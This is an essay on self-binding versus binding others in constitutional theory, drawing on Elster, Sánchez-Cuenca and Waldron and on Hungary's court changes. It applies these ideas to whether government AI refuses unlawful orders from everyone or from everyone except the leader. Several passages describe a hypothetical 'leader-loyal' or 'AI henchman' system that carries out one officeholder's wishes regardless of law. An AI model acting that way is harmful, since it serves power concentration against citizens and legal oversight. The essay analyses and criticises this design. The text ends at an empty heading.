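# Binding Oneself and Binding Others: Which Limits on State AI Would Officeholders Choose?

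## What it means to bind oneself and to bind others

A president binds himself when he accepts that his government's AI systems will refuse his own unlawful orders. If he instead has them refuse unlawful orders from ministers, generals and clerks but still do whatever he asks, he binds only others. He can present either limit on state AI as restraint, but only the first limits what he himself can do.

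Political theorists distinguish between self-binding and binding others. In self-binding, an actor restricts his own later options, or attaches drawbacks to them, in a way he cannot easily undo. In binding others, an actor restricts someone else's options, whether or not he calls it self-restraint. The distinction comes mainly from the study of constitutions, but it applies to any rule about power, including rules about what government AI may do and for whom. It matters because such rules usually need the consent of the incumbent, meaning the person or group in office when the rule is chosen. An incumbent will want to know how much he would give up under a limit, and he gives up very little if it binds only other people.

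### The ropes and the wax

The standard example of binding oneself comes from Homer's *Odyssey* (in Murray's translation of 1919). The goddess Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. She tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to listen, to have the crew tie him hand and foot to the mast. If he begs them to let him go, they should add more rope. Ulysses follows her advice. When the song begins, he signals to the crew to untie him, but two of them pull the ropes tighter. Once the ship is out of earshot, the crew take out the wax and untie him.

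Ulysses binds himself when he has his crew tie him to the mast. While calm, he removes an option that he expects to want later, and he leaves the crew in control of the ropes. He binds others when he plugs the crew's ears with wax, because he is deciding what they may hear. Elster (2000) cites the wax when he explains, in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to his book on the subject, why he no longer thinks self-binding is the essence of constitution-making.

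The way Ulysses reports Circe's advice also fits the politics. Circe leaves it up to him whether to listen ("if thou thyself hast a will to listen"), but he tells the crew that she instructed him to ("Me alone she bade to listen"). The only man the rule allows to hear the song is also the one who explains the rule to everyone else, and he describes it in terms more favorable to himself than Circe's.

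The political scientist Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, distinguishes removing an option, as ropes do, from attaching an unwelcome consequence to it. His example of the second is a man with a weak will who authorises his boss to cut his wage by 5% for every extra kilo he puts on in a month. The man can still overeat, but he will think harder about it. A government AI that will not carry out an unlawful order works like the ropes. A rule that lets the president override the refusal but requires him to report each override to the legislature works like the wage cut.

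### Reflexive and transitive commitments

Sánchez-Cuenca also distinguishes reflexive commitments, in which people commit themselves, from transitive ones, in which they commit someone else. Many acts do both to varying degrees. When Hernán Cortés sank his boats before fighting the Aztecs, he made retreat impossible for both his men and himself. A purely transitive commitment, Sánchez-Cuenca writes, "coincides with the sheer exercise of power." He therefore reserves the word "commitment" for cases in which the author binds himself to at least some extent.

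He illustrates this with two invented laws. A devout government forbids shops to open on Sundays and writes the ban into the constitution, where only a two-thirds majority and a referendum can remove it. Another government amends the constitution to forbid the government to subsidise public enterprises. Both governments have made their rule hard to reverse. But the Sunday law doesn't otherwise restrict the government that passed it, because that government runs no shops. The subsidy law also prevents the government that passed it from paying a subsidy when it will badly want to, such as when a state-owned mine is losing money and the miners are on strike.

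Committing oneself to keep a rule is different from being subject to its restrictions. A president who exempts himself from AI refusals could entrench that arrangement and even give up the power to repeal it. He would then have bound himself only in the thin sense that he could no longer change the rule, and AI systems would still never refuse him.

### Sorting a rule

Four questions are enough to classify most rules: who chose the rule, whose options it reduces, when it takes effect, and who can waive, interpret or repeal it. The table applies these questions to the examples so far, with the details of the two AI rules filled in for illustration.

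| Rule | Who chose it | Whose options shrink | From when | Who can waive, interpret or repeal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ropes on Ulysses | Ulysses | Ulysses | At once | The crew |
| Wax in the crew's ears | Ulysses | The crew | At once | The crew, who can pull it out |
| Constitutional ban on Sunday opening | The government | Shopkeepers | At once | Two-thirds of the legislature plus a referendum |
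| Constitutional ban on subsidies | The government | That government and later ones | At once | Whoever can amend the constitution |
| AI refuses all unlawful orders | The president and legislature | The president and everyone under him | At once | Courts and legislature |
| AI refuses all unlawful orders except the president's | The president | Everyone under him | At once | The president |

Besides the incumbent, a limit can restrict three groups: successors, subordinates and rivals. Successors will hold the office later. A head teacher who signs a ten-year uniform contract in her last term binds the next head. Subordinates take orders from the incumbent. A café owner binds his staff when he bans phones behind the counter but keeps his own in his apron. Rivals compete with the incumbent or hold other offices. A shopkeeper who has never owned a pavement sign binds his rivals when he persuades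 the traders' association to ban such signs.

An exemption here means any feature of a rule that frees the rule-maker from it, even if the rule covers him on paper. The open form is a named exception ("this section does not apply to the president"), which anyone can read and object to. The less visible forms are a start date after he expects to leave office, a waiver that only he can grant, and sole control over interpretation or repeal.

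The US Congress tried to bind itself in 1985 by passing the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which aimed to balance the federal budget by 1991 and required automatic spending cuts whenever the deficit exceeded its target. Sánchez-Cuenca lists several ways Congress could avoid the cuts. It openly exempted some crucial programmes, and the cuts applied only to very large overshoots. Members could also use accounting tricks or rewrite the schedule, as they did in 1987. Most importantly, Congress could repeal the law in the same way it had passed it, and it did so in 1990. The 1991 deficit was $265 billion.

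But a limit can still be worth something when those who set it keep the power to repeal it. In 1934 Congress gave the president authority to negotiate tariff cuts of up to 50%. The authority would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. One supporter told the House that any schoolboy knew Congress could take the power back. Sánchez-Cuenca thinks the congressman overlooked that, for a while, the president had real freedom of action and Congress had given some up. Like most political bindings, this one was partial.

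Control of the interpreter is harder to excuse, and Sánchez-Cuenca's account of delegation explains why. Suppose a ruler hands a decision to an agent because he does not trust himself to make it well later. If he keeps tight control of the agent, the delegation makes no difference, because the incentive that would have led him to break his plan will lead him to order the agent to break it. By the same reasoning, a president who can dismiss the lawyer who tells government AI what counts as unlawful is in much the same position as a president with a named exception, though he can present the arrangement more favorably.

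No political constraint binds as securely as a real rope. Article 79 of the German Basic Law puts certain articles beyond amendment, yet on Sánchez-Cuenca's reading a majority could amend Article 79 itself, and any constitution fails if enough people stop believing in it. The definition of self-binding therefore says "cannot easily undo" rather than "cannot undo". The Harvard Law Review article *Parchment and Politics* asks what motive a popular president would have to keep to constitutional limits that stand in the way of what he wants now.

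### Two reasons to accept a limit

Ulysses feared his own weakness. Some officeholders may too, but two less personal motives carry most of the weight in politics.

The insurance motive for accepting a limit on an office is that a rival may hold it next. This motive is stronger for a party that expects to lose the coming election than for one that expects to govern for twenty years.

People act on the credibility motive when they accept a limit on themselves because others will lend to them, ally with them or obey them only if they cannot go back on their word. For instance, if a king can seize property at will, lenders may doubt his promise to repay a loan until he has lost the power to break it.

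The two motives favour different rules. Lenders and allies worry about what the incumbent himself will do, so a limit that begins after he leaves does nothing for his credibility. If he wants insurance against a rival, a limit that begins when the rival takes office is enough, and he would probably prefer it. Such a rule is hard to get because exemptions tend to attach to offices rather than people. If government AI obeys "the president" without regard to law, it will also obey the next president, who may use it against his predecessor first.

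### AI that answers to the institution, and AI that answers to the leader

An institution-answering AI follows law and lawful procedure, and refuses even its highest-ranking user when his orders conflict with them. A leader-loyal AI carries out the wishes of one officeholder regardless of the law. By these definitions, the second president's system is leader-loyal, no matter how strictly it makes his clerks follow the law.

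The first kind is close to what *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, 2025) proposes for high-stakes settings such as government. The paper calls the opposite design an "AI henchman", an agent loyal to its user that treats the law purely as a risk to manage. A competent henchman would break few laws. The paper compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid a traffic stop. A leader-loyal system could therefore do ordinary office work for years without a single irregularity, and its colleagues might learn that it put the leader above the law only when the leader wanted something illegal.

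The idea that a servant can obey by refusing an order is much older than computers. In *Of Monarchy (Continuation)*, a chapter of his *Political Treatise*, the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza argued that a kingdom's fundamental laws are the king's standing decrees, so ministers who refuse to carry out a contrary order are obeying him completely. Ulysses' crew obeyed him in this way when they refused to untie him from the mast. Spinoza added that kings often tell their judges to make no exception even for the king.

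That settles which order wins when the crew can tell the two apart, but they can't always. Krzysztof Pelc writes in an essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound* that he likes to ask his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Homer's crew could tell because they had a clear instruction in advance and their captain was visibly out of his mind. Military officers have a harder task. US doctrine tells them to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, finds no comparable rule for orders that are lawful on their face yet raise constitutional concerns. AI systems face the same problem. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, argues that once AI refuses illegal orders, a great deal depends on how someone has turned "the law" into something the system can apply. He also treats lawful orders that concentrate power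 as a separate hard case, and an AI system that checks only for legality would not refuse them.

The choice between the two designs bears on the concentration of power because rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. Spinoza observed that a king cannot hold everyone down by fear on his own. His power rests on the courage and loyalty of his soldiers, which is why kings flatter them and overlook their vices. Soldiers and officials might refuse an order, and this limits a ruler whether or not he has agreed to be limited. When Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in the US Supreme Court's presidential immunity case, imagined a president ordering Seal Team Six to assassinate a rival, commentators replied, as an article in Lawfare recounts, that the soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse whether or not the president was immune. The threat of prosecution can therefore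 deter subordinates even when the president is immune, but it cannot deter an AI system, which has no fear of punishment. If leader-loyal AI takes over enough of the work of soldiers and officials, the leader can have his orders carried out without earning anyone's loyalty. A rule that makes AI refuse unlawful orders from everyone except him may then leave him stronger than no rule at all, since it stops ministers and generals who might have used AI unlawfully against him.

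## How Jon Elster changed his mind about constitutions

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist and the best-known theorist of self-binding, came to doubt that constitution-makers do much of it. His book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979, revised 1984) is mostly about individuals who know that their will is weak and arrange their surroundings to limit the damage. But Elster also suggested that some democratic institutions do the same for a whole society, and gave periodic elections and independent central banks as examples.

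Voters who could dismiss their representatives on any day of the year might do so in anger and later regret it. If they vote only every few years, their anger has time to pass. Elster described elections as "the electorate's method of binding itself and of protecting itself against its own impulsiveness". *Ulysses Rebound*, Rothwell's (2025) dissertation on constitutional precommitment (another word for self-binding), opens with that sentence. The central bank example is similar, since a government that can't give orders to the bank can't print money whenever it is tempted to. Elster noted at the time that the comparison with Ulysses was only partly valid, and that one could dispute whether a society binds "itself".

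### Seip's remark

In *Compromisos previos y constitucionalismo*, an essay written partly as self-criticism, Elster decided that the hedge had not gone far enough. He had treated a collectivity as if it were one large person, and he now thought this could be very misleading. The essay came out in Spanish before *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he made the same admission in English. The historian Jens Arup Seip, his friend and mentor, had helped to change his mind by remarking that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. Elster thinks Seip exaggerated, but that the remark is probably nearer the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making.

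His first example comes from the French Revolution. In July 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was sitting, and in September he ordered a regiment stationed in Flanders to march on Paris. These moves set off the uprisings of 14 July and of 5 and 6 October, and the assembly prevailed. It remembered the episode when it wrote the constitution of 3 September 1791, under which the king could not bring or keep a regiment within 30,000 toises (about 59 kilometres) of the legislature unless the legislature requested or agreed to it.

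The assembly chose this rule without the king. It took options away from him, and only the assembly could waive it. As Elster puts it, the king had a veto in the constitution but not over the constitution. Someone who knew only the finished text might think the nation was restraining its own army.

The rule still limited the head of state, and it did not depend on his goodwill. Binding others is a poor substitute for self-restraint when a president binds his clerks, but a much better one when a legislature binds a president, provided the legislature is strong enough, as the French assembly was after October 1789. A parliament could limit the government's use of AI against it in the same way.

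The other example is hypothetical. Suppose the members of a constituent assembly vote by simple majority to protect certain property rights from legislation, and require a two-thirds majority in a later legislature to change this. Elster gives several reasons to doubt that this is self-restraint. The majority is binding the minority that voted against the rule. The French politician Sieyès held that a majority's opinion becomes the general will as soon as the majority has spoken, and the assembly of 1789–91 took this so seriously that it didn't count the votes for and against a proposal. Elster finds this view impossible to accept. Also, where few people have the vote, a majority of the framers may represent a minority of the population and may want to restrict the larger electorate they expect in the future. Elster quotes Thornton Anderson, who interpreted the American framers' defence of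 property this way.

The trick works under universal suffrage too. If 51% of the framers favour property rights but expect opinion to turn against them, they can use their majority now to require a 67% vote to repeal those rights. The rights will then survive even if support falls to 34%. Like Sánchez-Cuenca's devout government with its Sunday law, these framers have lost only an option they never expect to want.

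### Nobody outside holds the rope

Elster also doubts that anyone can bind a society at all. A man who fears he will squander an inheritance can buy a certificate that the bank won't cash for a year, however much he pleads. Elster writes that nothing external to society could play the bank's part, except international institutions with powers of enforcement, such as the International Monetary Fund. Otherwise, the people whom a constitution restrains, or others much like them, also run the institutions that are supposed to restrain them. Even if nobody may lawfully amend a clause, they can still act outside the constitution.

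They often don't need to go that far. When India's supreme court has struck down legislation, parliament has regularly responded by amending the constitution, and Austria's parliament has done the same. Both parliaments complied with their constitutions, but Elster thinks they violated constitutionalism, by which he means a general disposition to leave the constitution and its judges alone.

Poland gave him a purer case. A clause left over from the communist constitution let parliament overturn decisions of the constitutional court, and an ordinary statute required a two-thirds vote to do so. Since a simple majority could amend the statute, the two-thirds requirement did not really constrain parliament. In October 1992 the lower house also changed its own standing orders, which had required a two-thirds vote to reject the Senate's amendments to a constitutional law. Under the new rule, such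 amendments failed unless two-thirds voted for them. The house then voted down the Senate's amendments to the new constitution.

Binding a society more tightly may not help. Tocqueville, who served on the committee that drafted the French constitution of 1848, later wrote that one should treat the French like lunatics whom one takes care not to restrain for fear of enraging them. He preferred to make orderly change easy.

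A government's own AI systems are inside society in Elster's sense. If the president's staff can retrain or replace a system, a rule requiring it to refuse him is about as insecure as the Polish two-thirds.

### What Elster kept

Elster kept the idea of constitutional self-binding but decided that he had treated several separate questions as one. The functional question is whether a provision in fact restrains political actors in a beneficial way, no matter who adopted it or why. The explanatory question is whether the people who voted for the provision meant to restrict their own freedom of action and that of whoever would later be in their position. The normative question is whether a country ought to adopt some new restriction.

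Elster's old account of elections fails as an explanation. Periodic elections may cool tempers, but it doesn't follow that voters introduced them for that purpose. "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind," he wrote in *Ulysses Unbound*. He suggests that politicians' motives better explain why voters can't recall their representatives at will. The slip embarrassed him because one of his aims in *Ulysses and the Sirens* had been to stop people from explaining institutions by their useful effects without evidence.

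A provision can have good effects that nobody intended. Majority voting can produce cycles, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Economists have proved that requiring a 64% majority prevents such cycles, under fairly weak assumptions about what combinations of preferences people hold. Elster is certain that nobody put supermajority requirements into constitutions for this reason, but they may prevent cycles anyway. He adds that such an effect can sometimes explain why people keep an institution that others set up for different reasons, and gives two-chamber parliaments as an example.

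Citizens who want to know whether a limit on state AI protects them need to look at what it does. Predicting which limits incumbents will choose requires looking at their purposes, and Elster lists few cases in which people genuinely set out to bind themselves.

Elster's first example is Hungary, whose constituent assembly created a constitutional court in 1989–90 with power to strike down legislation. He calls this an explicit act of self-binding, since parliament was setting up a body that could overrule it. Romania's assembly, by contrast, made it possible in 1991 for the legislature to overturn the constitutional court's decisions. Elster also counts as self-binding the Czech constituent parliament's 1992 decision to bar the government from managing the central bank. In a parliamentary system the majority forms the government, so a majority that restrains the government restrains its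 own leaders.

These verdicts are based on the structure of the rules. Elster does not document what the Hungarian members were thinking, although his own standard for an explanation requires it. Some may have wanted protection from whoever won the next election, the insurance motive studied in formal models.

### The promise nobody believes

The central bank still works as an example even if a society doesn't have a weak will, because it requires only a promise that others have reason to doubt. Elster describes the problem as a game between Adam and Eve, in which Adam moves first. If he plays safe, he gets 2 and Eve gets *d*. If he relies on Eve's promise and she keeps it, he gets 3 and she gets *a*. If she breaks it, he gets less than 2 and she gets *b*. Eve's payoffs are ranked *b* > *a* > *d*. Adam can see that Eve would gain by breaking her promise once he relied on it, so he plays safe.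 Both get less than if he had trusted her and she had kept her word.

Eve can solve this by binding herself with an enforceable contract to pay a penalty if she breaks her word. If the penalty is larger than *b* − *a*, she will keep her word and Adam can rely on her. She gains *a* − *d* from this arrangement, so she will pay up to that much for it. If the contract costs between *a* − *d* and *a* − *d* + 1, the two would still gain jointly, but Eve will not pay for it alone. Adam can't usefully give her money towards it in advance, since she would keep the money and not bind herself.

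A government faces this problem with unions and employers. It announces that it will hold inflation at zero. If they believe it, they agree on modest wages, and the government can then expand the money supply, which lowers real wages and creates jobs. But they expect this, so they agree on higher wages, and the country gets inflation without any extra jobs. Even a government that cares only about the public good has this problem, and it can solve it by giving control of the money supply to a central bank that it can't instruct.

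Norway chose a weaker device. Its government may instruct the central bank but must tell parliament when it does, which makes interfering politically riskier. A duty to report each override of an AI system's refusal would have a similar effect.

When China's leaders liberalised farming in the 1980s, farmers did not know how long the policy would last, and many spent their profits on luxuries instead of reinvesting them in the land. Elster writes that the leaders may have wanted to promise not to interfere, but they had all the power and so could not prevent themselves from using it. He concludes that effective self-binding may require a separation of powers, which a dictatorship by definition lacks. An officeholder who gets rid of every independent institution therefore loses the means of making a believable promise. This is a reason not to wait until a leader has concentrated power and hope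 that he will then see the advantages of restraint.

### The Hungarian court after 2010

Elster's best example has since fared badly. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in 2010. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski 2026) describes the next sixteen years as a comprehensive destruction of checks and balances. The court survived, but the governing party came to choose its judges alone. One of them, Csaba Hende, had been Orbán's defence minister and had sat in parliament for Fidesz for about twenty years, according to taz's *Verfassungsreform in Ungarn*.

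Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, then won its own two-thirds majority in April 2026. On 13 July parliament passed a seventeenth amendment to the constitution, which removed the president, Tamás Sulyok, and set an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges. It also capped service in parliament at twelve years and barred anyone who has reached the cap from serving as a constitutional judge. Hende had to leave at once, and the terms of four more judges ended on 1 September, as HírTv's *Toroczkai László* (2026) reports. On 27 July parliament elected Hende's successor, the law professor Pál Sonnevend, by 138 votes to six, while Fidesz boycotted the vote. In junge Welt's *Magyar-Partei wählt erstmals Verfassungsrichter* (2026), Amnesty International complains that one party made the choice without consulting anyone, as under Orbán.

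Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, considers the removals perilous but necessary for the rule of law. He may be right. A new government that left its predecessor's loyalists in charge of judicial review would be accepting a limit that Fidesz had arranged for it. Even so, the new government is binding others. The twelve-year cap is worded as a general rule, but it affects Fidesz veterans now and will not affect a new party much for years. Sulyok's position was close to that of Louis XVI in 1791. According to taz, Sulyok sharply criticised the amendment that deposed him, but he saw no way to stop it and signed it.

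Elster had expected supermajority rules to slow constitutional change partly because large majorities are rare, but in Hungary they are common. Sadurski reports that 54% of the vote gave Fidesz 67.8% of the seats in 2022 and Tisza 70% in 2026. A party can therefore win two-thirds of the seats with little more than half the vote. Hungary's founders had not included an override clause like Romania's, but any party with that share of the vote could change the constitution and pick the judges, which gave it more power than an override would have. Parliament did bind itself in 1989–90 by giving up the last word, but this lasted only until a government had the votes to take it back and wanted to use them.

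### Cold decisions and hot ones

In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, published in the *Texas Law Review*, Elster (2003) returns to the ambiguities of precommitment. He distinguishes strategic from nonstrategic precommitment and examines the traditional claim that precommitment is a cold decision that forestalls hot ones later. Ulysses' precommitment is nonstrategic because he distrusts his later self and would have reason to tie himself up even if nobody else's behaviour depended on it. Eve, who is calm throughout, precommits strategically, binding herself to change what Adam expects of her.

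One act can serve both purposes. After winning the civil war, Julius Caesar found letters that other Romans had written to his enemy Pompey, and he burned them. Seneca praised him for wanting to avoid even the possibility of anger. Burning the letters also left the men who had written them with less to fear from Caesar, which helps a ruler who needs the cooperation of former opponents.

An officeholder who acts on the credibility motive is precommitting strategically, and he may do so even if he trusts himself completely. When precommitment is supposed to be nonstrategic, we can't assume that the rule-makers are the dispassionate party. Elster had already observed that demands for a new constitution tend to arise in a crisis. For example, the assembly that kept the king's regiments at a distance had recently faced them close by.

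### Holmes and Waldron

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, responds to the old complaint that a framework ratified two centuries ago shouldn't have such power over people today. According to Kis, in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes's main answer is that people can't decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. If the members of a club argue at every meeting about who has a vote, they will never get to the budget. Founders who make the decision procedure hard to change therefore enable later generations to act, and they have reason to do so even if everyone will always be perfectly rational.

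This defends constitutional limits without relying on the story about sober founders and drunken successors, but it doesn't show that the founders bind themselves. Holmes gives a reason why later generations should be glad that somebody else bound them, which in Elster's terms is a functional and normative argument. Holmes's other point, that elites bind themselves when they gain by it, does concern motives. Elster doesn't dispute it, since Eve does exactly that. The usual historical example is the English crown's dealings with its creditors after 1688.

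A later chapter, *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, takes the point about procedure further and calls the Ulysses analogy "abortive". Ulysses exists before he gives his order, but a people has no collective will until some rule settles whose votes count and how. The people therefore can't have first willed that rule and then imposed it on itself.

Jeremy Waldron, who took up the subject in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998), thinks Holmes has in effect changed the topic. As Kis reports Waldron's view, settling on a procedure is only a "pre-decision", because whatever people later decide by it will be valid. Precommitment proper makes a particular decision harder to take. Constitutional rights that judges enforce against a legislature are meant to do that, but Waldron argues that the story of Ulysses can't justify them. Outbreaks of mass hysteria are short, and a compulsory delay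 would deal with them while leaving the majority in charge. Disagreement in good faith does last, but a later majority that rejects what an earlier one entrenched hasn't gone mad, and there is no reason to treat the earlier opinion as the community's real one.

Waldron also objects that a community does not control itself through judges in the way that Ulysses controlled himself through his crew. The crew carried out his exact instruction, whereas judges receive abstract principles and have to decide for themselves what these require. An AI system ordered to obey "the law" would be in the judges' position.

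Elster is usually credited with the idea that a society binds itself with a constitution as Ulysses bound himself to the mast, and Waldron is usually seen as an opponent of that idea. By the late 1990s they agreed that a society is many people who disagree, so it lacks the single self that the comparison needs. Waldron wants the legislature left free, but Elster still sees good reasons for entrenched rules. The main one is stability, because people plan and invest over longer periods if they can be reasonably sure that certain basic rights will remain.

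### Replies to the "binding others" objection

Kis, writing in 2009, replies that Waldron's objections to judicial review also apply to parliaments. Elected representatives are a tiny group too, they use their own judgment, and a majority of citizens may disagree with them. If these facts make judicial review incompatible with self-government, they make parliaments incompatible with it as well. Rousseau accepted that conclusion, but Waldron does not. Kis suggests a looser model of precommitment, in which a people commits itself to a procedure that is more likely than others to produce correct decisions. This rules out some of the bad decisions that a worse procedure would have allowed, and it makes sense even if nobody's judgment is impaired.

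Kis's reply to Waldron is good, but it has less force against Seip because Kis accepts Waldron's assumption that citizens and officials care about justice and the common good. That assumption is reasonable for judging whether judicial review is legitimate in principle. However, it leaves out officials who want a rule because it will hamper their opponents.

Rothwell thinks both sides wrongly assume that a commitment is genuine only if a person imposed it on himself. In her view, whether someone is committed is often outside his control. If she is right, a president can have genuine commitments under a constitution he never voted for. But Seip's remark was about what people are trying to do when they make rules, and it could be true even if everyone they bind ends up genuinely committed.

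### How much of the revision stands

Seip's remark is not literally true. The Czech parliamentary majority did restrict a government that it would itself form, and Eve shows why a self-interested ruler might do the same. But the remark is still a good presumption. Anyone who claims that rule-makers have bound themselves should be able to name something the rule-makers are likely to want and can no longer get. The French troop rule and the 67% threshold for property rights both fail this test.

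Elster's claim that nothing stands outside society needs a qualification, which he supplies himself: the separation of powers has no counterpart in an individual's life. A society can't have an outsider bind it, but powers within it, such as a king and an assembly, can limit each other. This fails when the same people control the institutions that are supposed to limit each other, as happened in Hungary first under Orbán and then under Magyar.

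For anyone who wants leaders to limit themselves, the most discouraging part of Elster's revision is his view of which temptations they will guard against. A person who binds himself has a part that plans for the long run and can overrule the rest. Elster denies that any group in society has a right to play that role, and he thinks those who claim it are usually opportunists. When a Norwegian party proposed a constitutional provision reserving oil revenue for future pensions, it cited the welfare of later generations, but Elster thinks the votes of older people were a more important motive.

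He found a harsher example in Bulgaria, where hostility to the Turkish minority made strong constitutional protection for minorities desirable. The majority in the constituent assembly shared that hostility, and the 1991 constitution gave minorities the weakest protection of any new constitution in Eastern Europe. Most of the protection it did give was due to pressure from the Council of Europe. Elster concludes that we can expect framers to guard against sudden passions, but not against permanent passions and interests. An officeholder's wish to stay in office and get his way is about as permanent as any political interest.

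Elster mentions one possible way around this, which is to have constitutional decisions take effect only after a delay of, say, ten years. The framers' short-term interests would then influence them much less, and they might write fairer rules. He calls the idea utopian, because countries that need a new constitution usually can't wait for it. The delay would also, in effect, exempt incumbents who expect to be gone in ten years.

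## Formal models of when an officeholder accepts limits on himself

A delayed limit burdens an incumbent little, but he would prefer a rule that never applied to him. A small calculation shows how much he would prefer it, and what would make him accept a limit that applies to him immediately. The calculation is much simpler than the published models, and its numbers are invented for illustration, not estimated.

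The incumbent holds office this term and keeps it next term with probability *p*. Unchecked power is worth *g* per term to whoever holds it. If a rival takes over with unchecked power, the incumbent loses *l*, which might represent his liberty, his property or his life's work. If he binds himself now, other people trust him, and their trust is worth *c* to him over the two terms. Everything else counts as zero. The table gives his expected payoff under four rules when *g* is 10 and *l* is 20.

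| Rule | Expected payoff | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | *g* + *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* | 8 | 17 |
| Limit on the office from next term | *g* | 10 | 10 |
| Limit on everyone but himself | *g* + *pg* | 16 | 19 |
| Limit on everyone, himself included, from now | *c* | *c* | *c* |

The incumbent always prefers the rule that exempts him to the delayed one, by a margin of *pg*, his chance of enjoying unchecked power for a second term. He also prefers the exempting rule to no limit, because it limits the rival who might replace him. An incumbent who can exempt himself from a rule will therefore want it, and may campaign for it sincerely, but his support is not evidence that he would accept the same limit on himself.

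The officeholder prefers the delayed rule to no limit only if his expected loss from losing office exceeds his expected gain from keeping it. This requires *p* to be below *l*/(*g* + *l*), which is two-thirds with these numbers. If he fears his rival more, so that *l* is 40, he will accept the delayed rule at any *p* below four-fifths.

He will bind himself fully only if *c*, the value he places on trust, is large. It has to exceed 16 when *p* is 0.6 and 19 when *p* is 0.9. If his rivals can refuse any rule that exempts him, the threshold falls. At 0.6 his best alternative is then the delayed rule, so *c* only has to exceed 10. At 0.9 his best alternative is no limit at all, which is worth 17 to him, so *c* still has to exceed 17. A veto over exemptions therefore lowers the threshold much more for an insecure incumbent than for a secure one, who can fall back on having no limit.

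These payoffs apply only if the exemption belongs to him personally. If it belongs to the office, as exemptions usually do, the exempting rule is worth only 8 or 17, the same as no limit. An insecure incumbent would then do better with the delayed rule.

### Insurance and mutual restraint

Political economists have mostly used *p* and *l* to explain independent courts. Ramseyer (1994), in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, traced judicial independence to politicians' expectations that elections will continue and that the party in power may lose one. The risk of losing gives that party a reason to keep courts independent as insurance. If nobody expects further elections, whoever holds power has no electoral defeat to insure against and so no reason to leave the judges alone. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (2001), in *When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent?*, developed the idea as a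 repeated game between alternating parties and used it to explain why judges fared differently in 1920s Japan, in Japan between 1950 and 1990, and on the US federal bench.

Two terms are too few to show why a party might restrain itself now, so suppose the same two parties compete for office every term without end. The winner can obey an independent court, and neither party gains or loses anything, or it can ignore the court, and it gains 10 while the other party loses 20. Once either party has ignored the court, neither obeys it again. If the parties are evenly matched, each then loses an average of 5 a term (half of 20 less half of 10). A party that ignores the court therefore gains 10 today and loses an average of 5 in every later term. It will obey the court if it values each term at least two-thirds as much as the one before.

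If one party instead wins 60% of the time, it loses only 2 a term without the court, so it needs more patience to obey. It must value each term at least five-sixths as much as the one before. If it wins more than two-thirds of the time, it does better without the court, and no amount of patience will make it obey. The weaker party would still keep the bargain, but the bargain lasts only if the stronger party keeps it too.

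In *When the Devil Turns …*, Stephenson (2003) explains independent judicial review as a way for competing parties to enforce restraint on each other. He finds that the parties' support for it lasts only if the political system is competitive enough, the judges' doctrine is moderate enough, and the parties are sufficiently far-sighted and averse to risk. The two-term illustration shows why risk aversion matters. When *p* is 0.7, having no limit gives a party a 70% chance of 20 and a 30% chance of −10, for an average of 11. The delayed rule guarantees 10, and a cautious party might well prefer that. Moderation matters because a party that expects to lose every important case has no reason to prefer the judges to its rival.

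In this bargain, the party in office binds itself now in return for its opponent's restraint later. The benefit *c* can therefore come from a rival who would otherwise retaliate, not only from lenders or foreign allies. The bargain also exposes a weakness in the exempting rule when the game goes on long enough, since an incumbent who limits his rival but not himself gives the rival a strong reason to remove those limits on taking office.

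Some politicians support an independent court for reasons other than fear of losing office. Whittington (2005), in *Interpose Your Friendly Hand*, argues that elected officials who can't carry out their whole programme may welcome an active, sympathetic court because it removes obstacles and lets them do more now. They formally accept a check on themselves, but in practice they use the court against others, and their support should weaken if the judges stop sympathising.

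### Tying successors through agencies

The same worries apply to the programmes that a government leaves behind. In a 1990 passage that Sánchez-Cuenca quotes, the political scientist Terry Moe points out that a governing party in a parliamentary system has two commitment problems. It can agree with its supporters on how to set up an agency and then break the agreement. Even if it keeps its word, the next government can destroy the agency.

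Moe expected uncertainty about the next election to make politicians insulate their agencies from later interference. Rui de Figueiredo, in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, objects that the effect depends on how much uncertainty there is. He models two groups in an infinitely repeated game and works out when reciprocity alone can keep policy stable. If each group expects to be in and out of office often enough, each can leave the other's programmes alone and expect the same treatment. A group that rarely wins has less to offer in return, and so has more reason to protect its programmes from later change when it does win. A group that usually wins has less reason to do this, because it would mostly be restricting its own later choices.

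In *Parchment and Politics*, Daryl Levinson summarises Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast's account of how politicians use procedure to "stack the deck" inside agencies. If an agency must announce its plans, hear objections and justify its decision on a record, the groups that the politicians favour get time to organise and grounds to complain, so the politicians don't have to follow every decision themselves. The procedure limits subordinates immediately and continues to limit them after someone else takes charge.

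Their most striking example is the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. They argue that Democrats in Congress expected to lose the presidency soon, and wrote procedures that made it hard for agencies to move policy away from the status quo. After more than a decade of Democratic presidents, the status quo was the New Deal. The Act also applied to the Democratic administration, but it mainly obstructed changes that administration was unlikely to want. Harry Truman then won the 1948 election, so Democratic administrations spent six years under limits meant as insurance against a Republican president. Politicians choose limits according to what they believe about *p*, and citizens can gain when those beliefs are wrong.

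### Tying successors through debt

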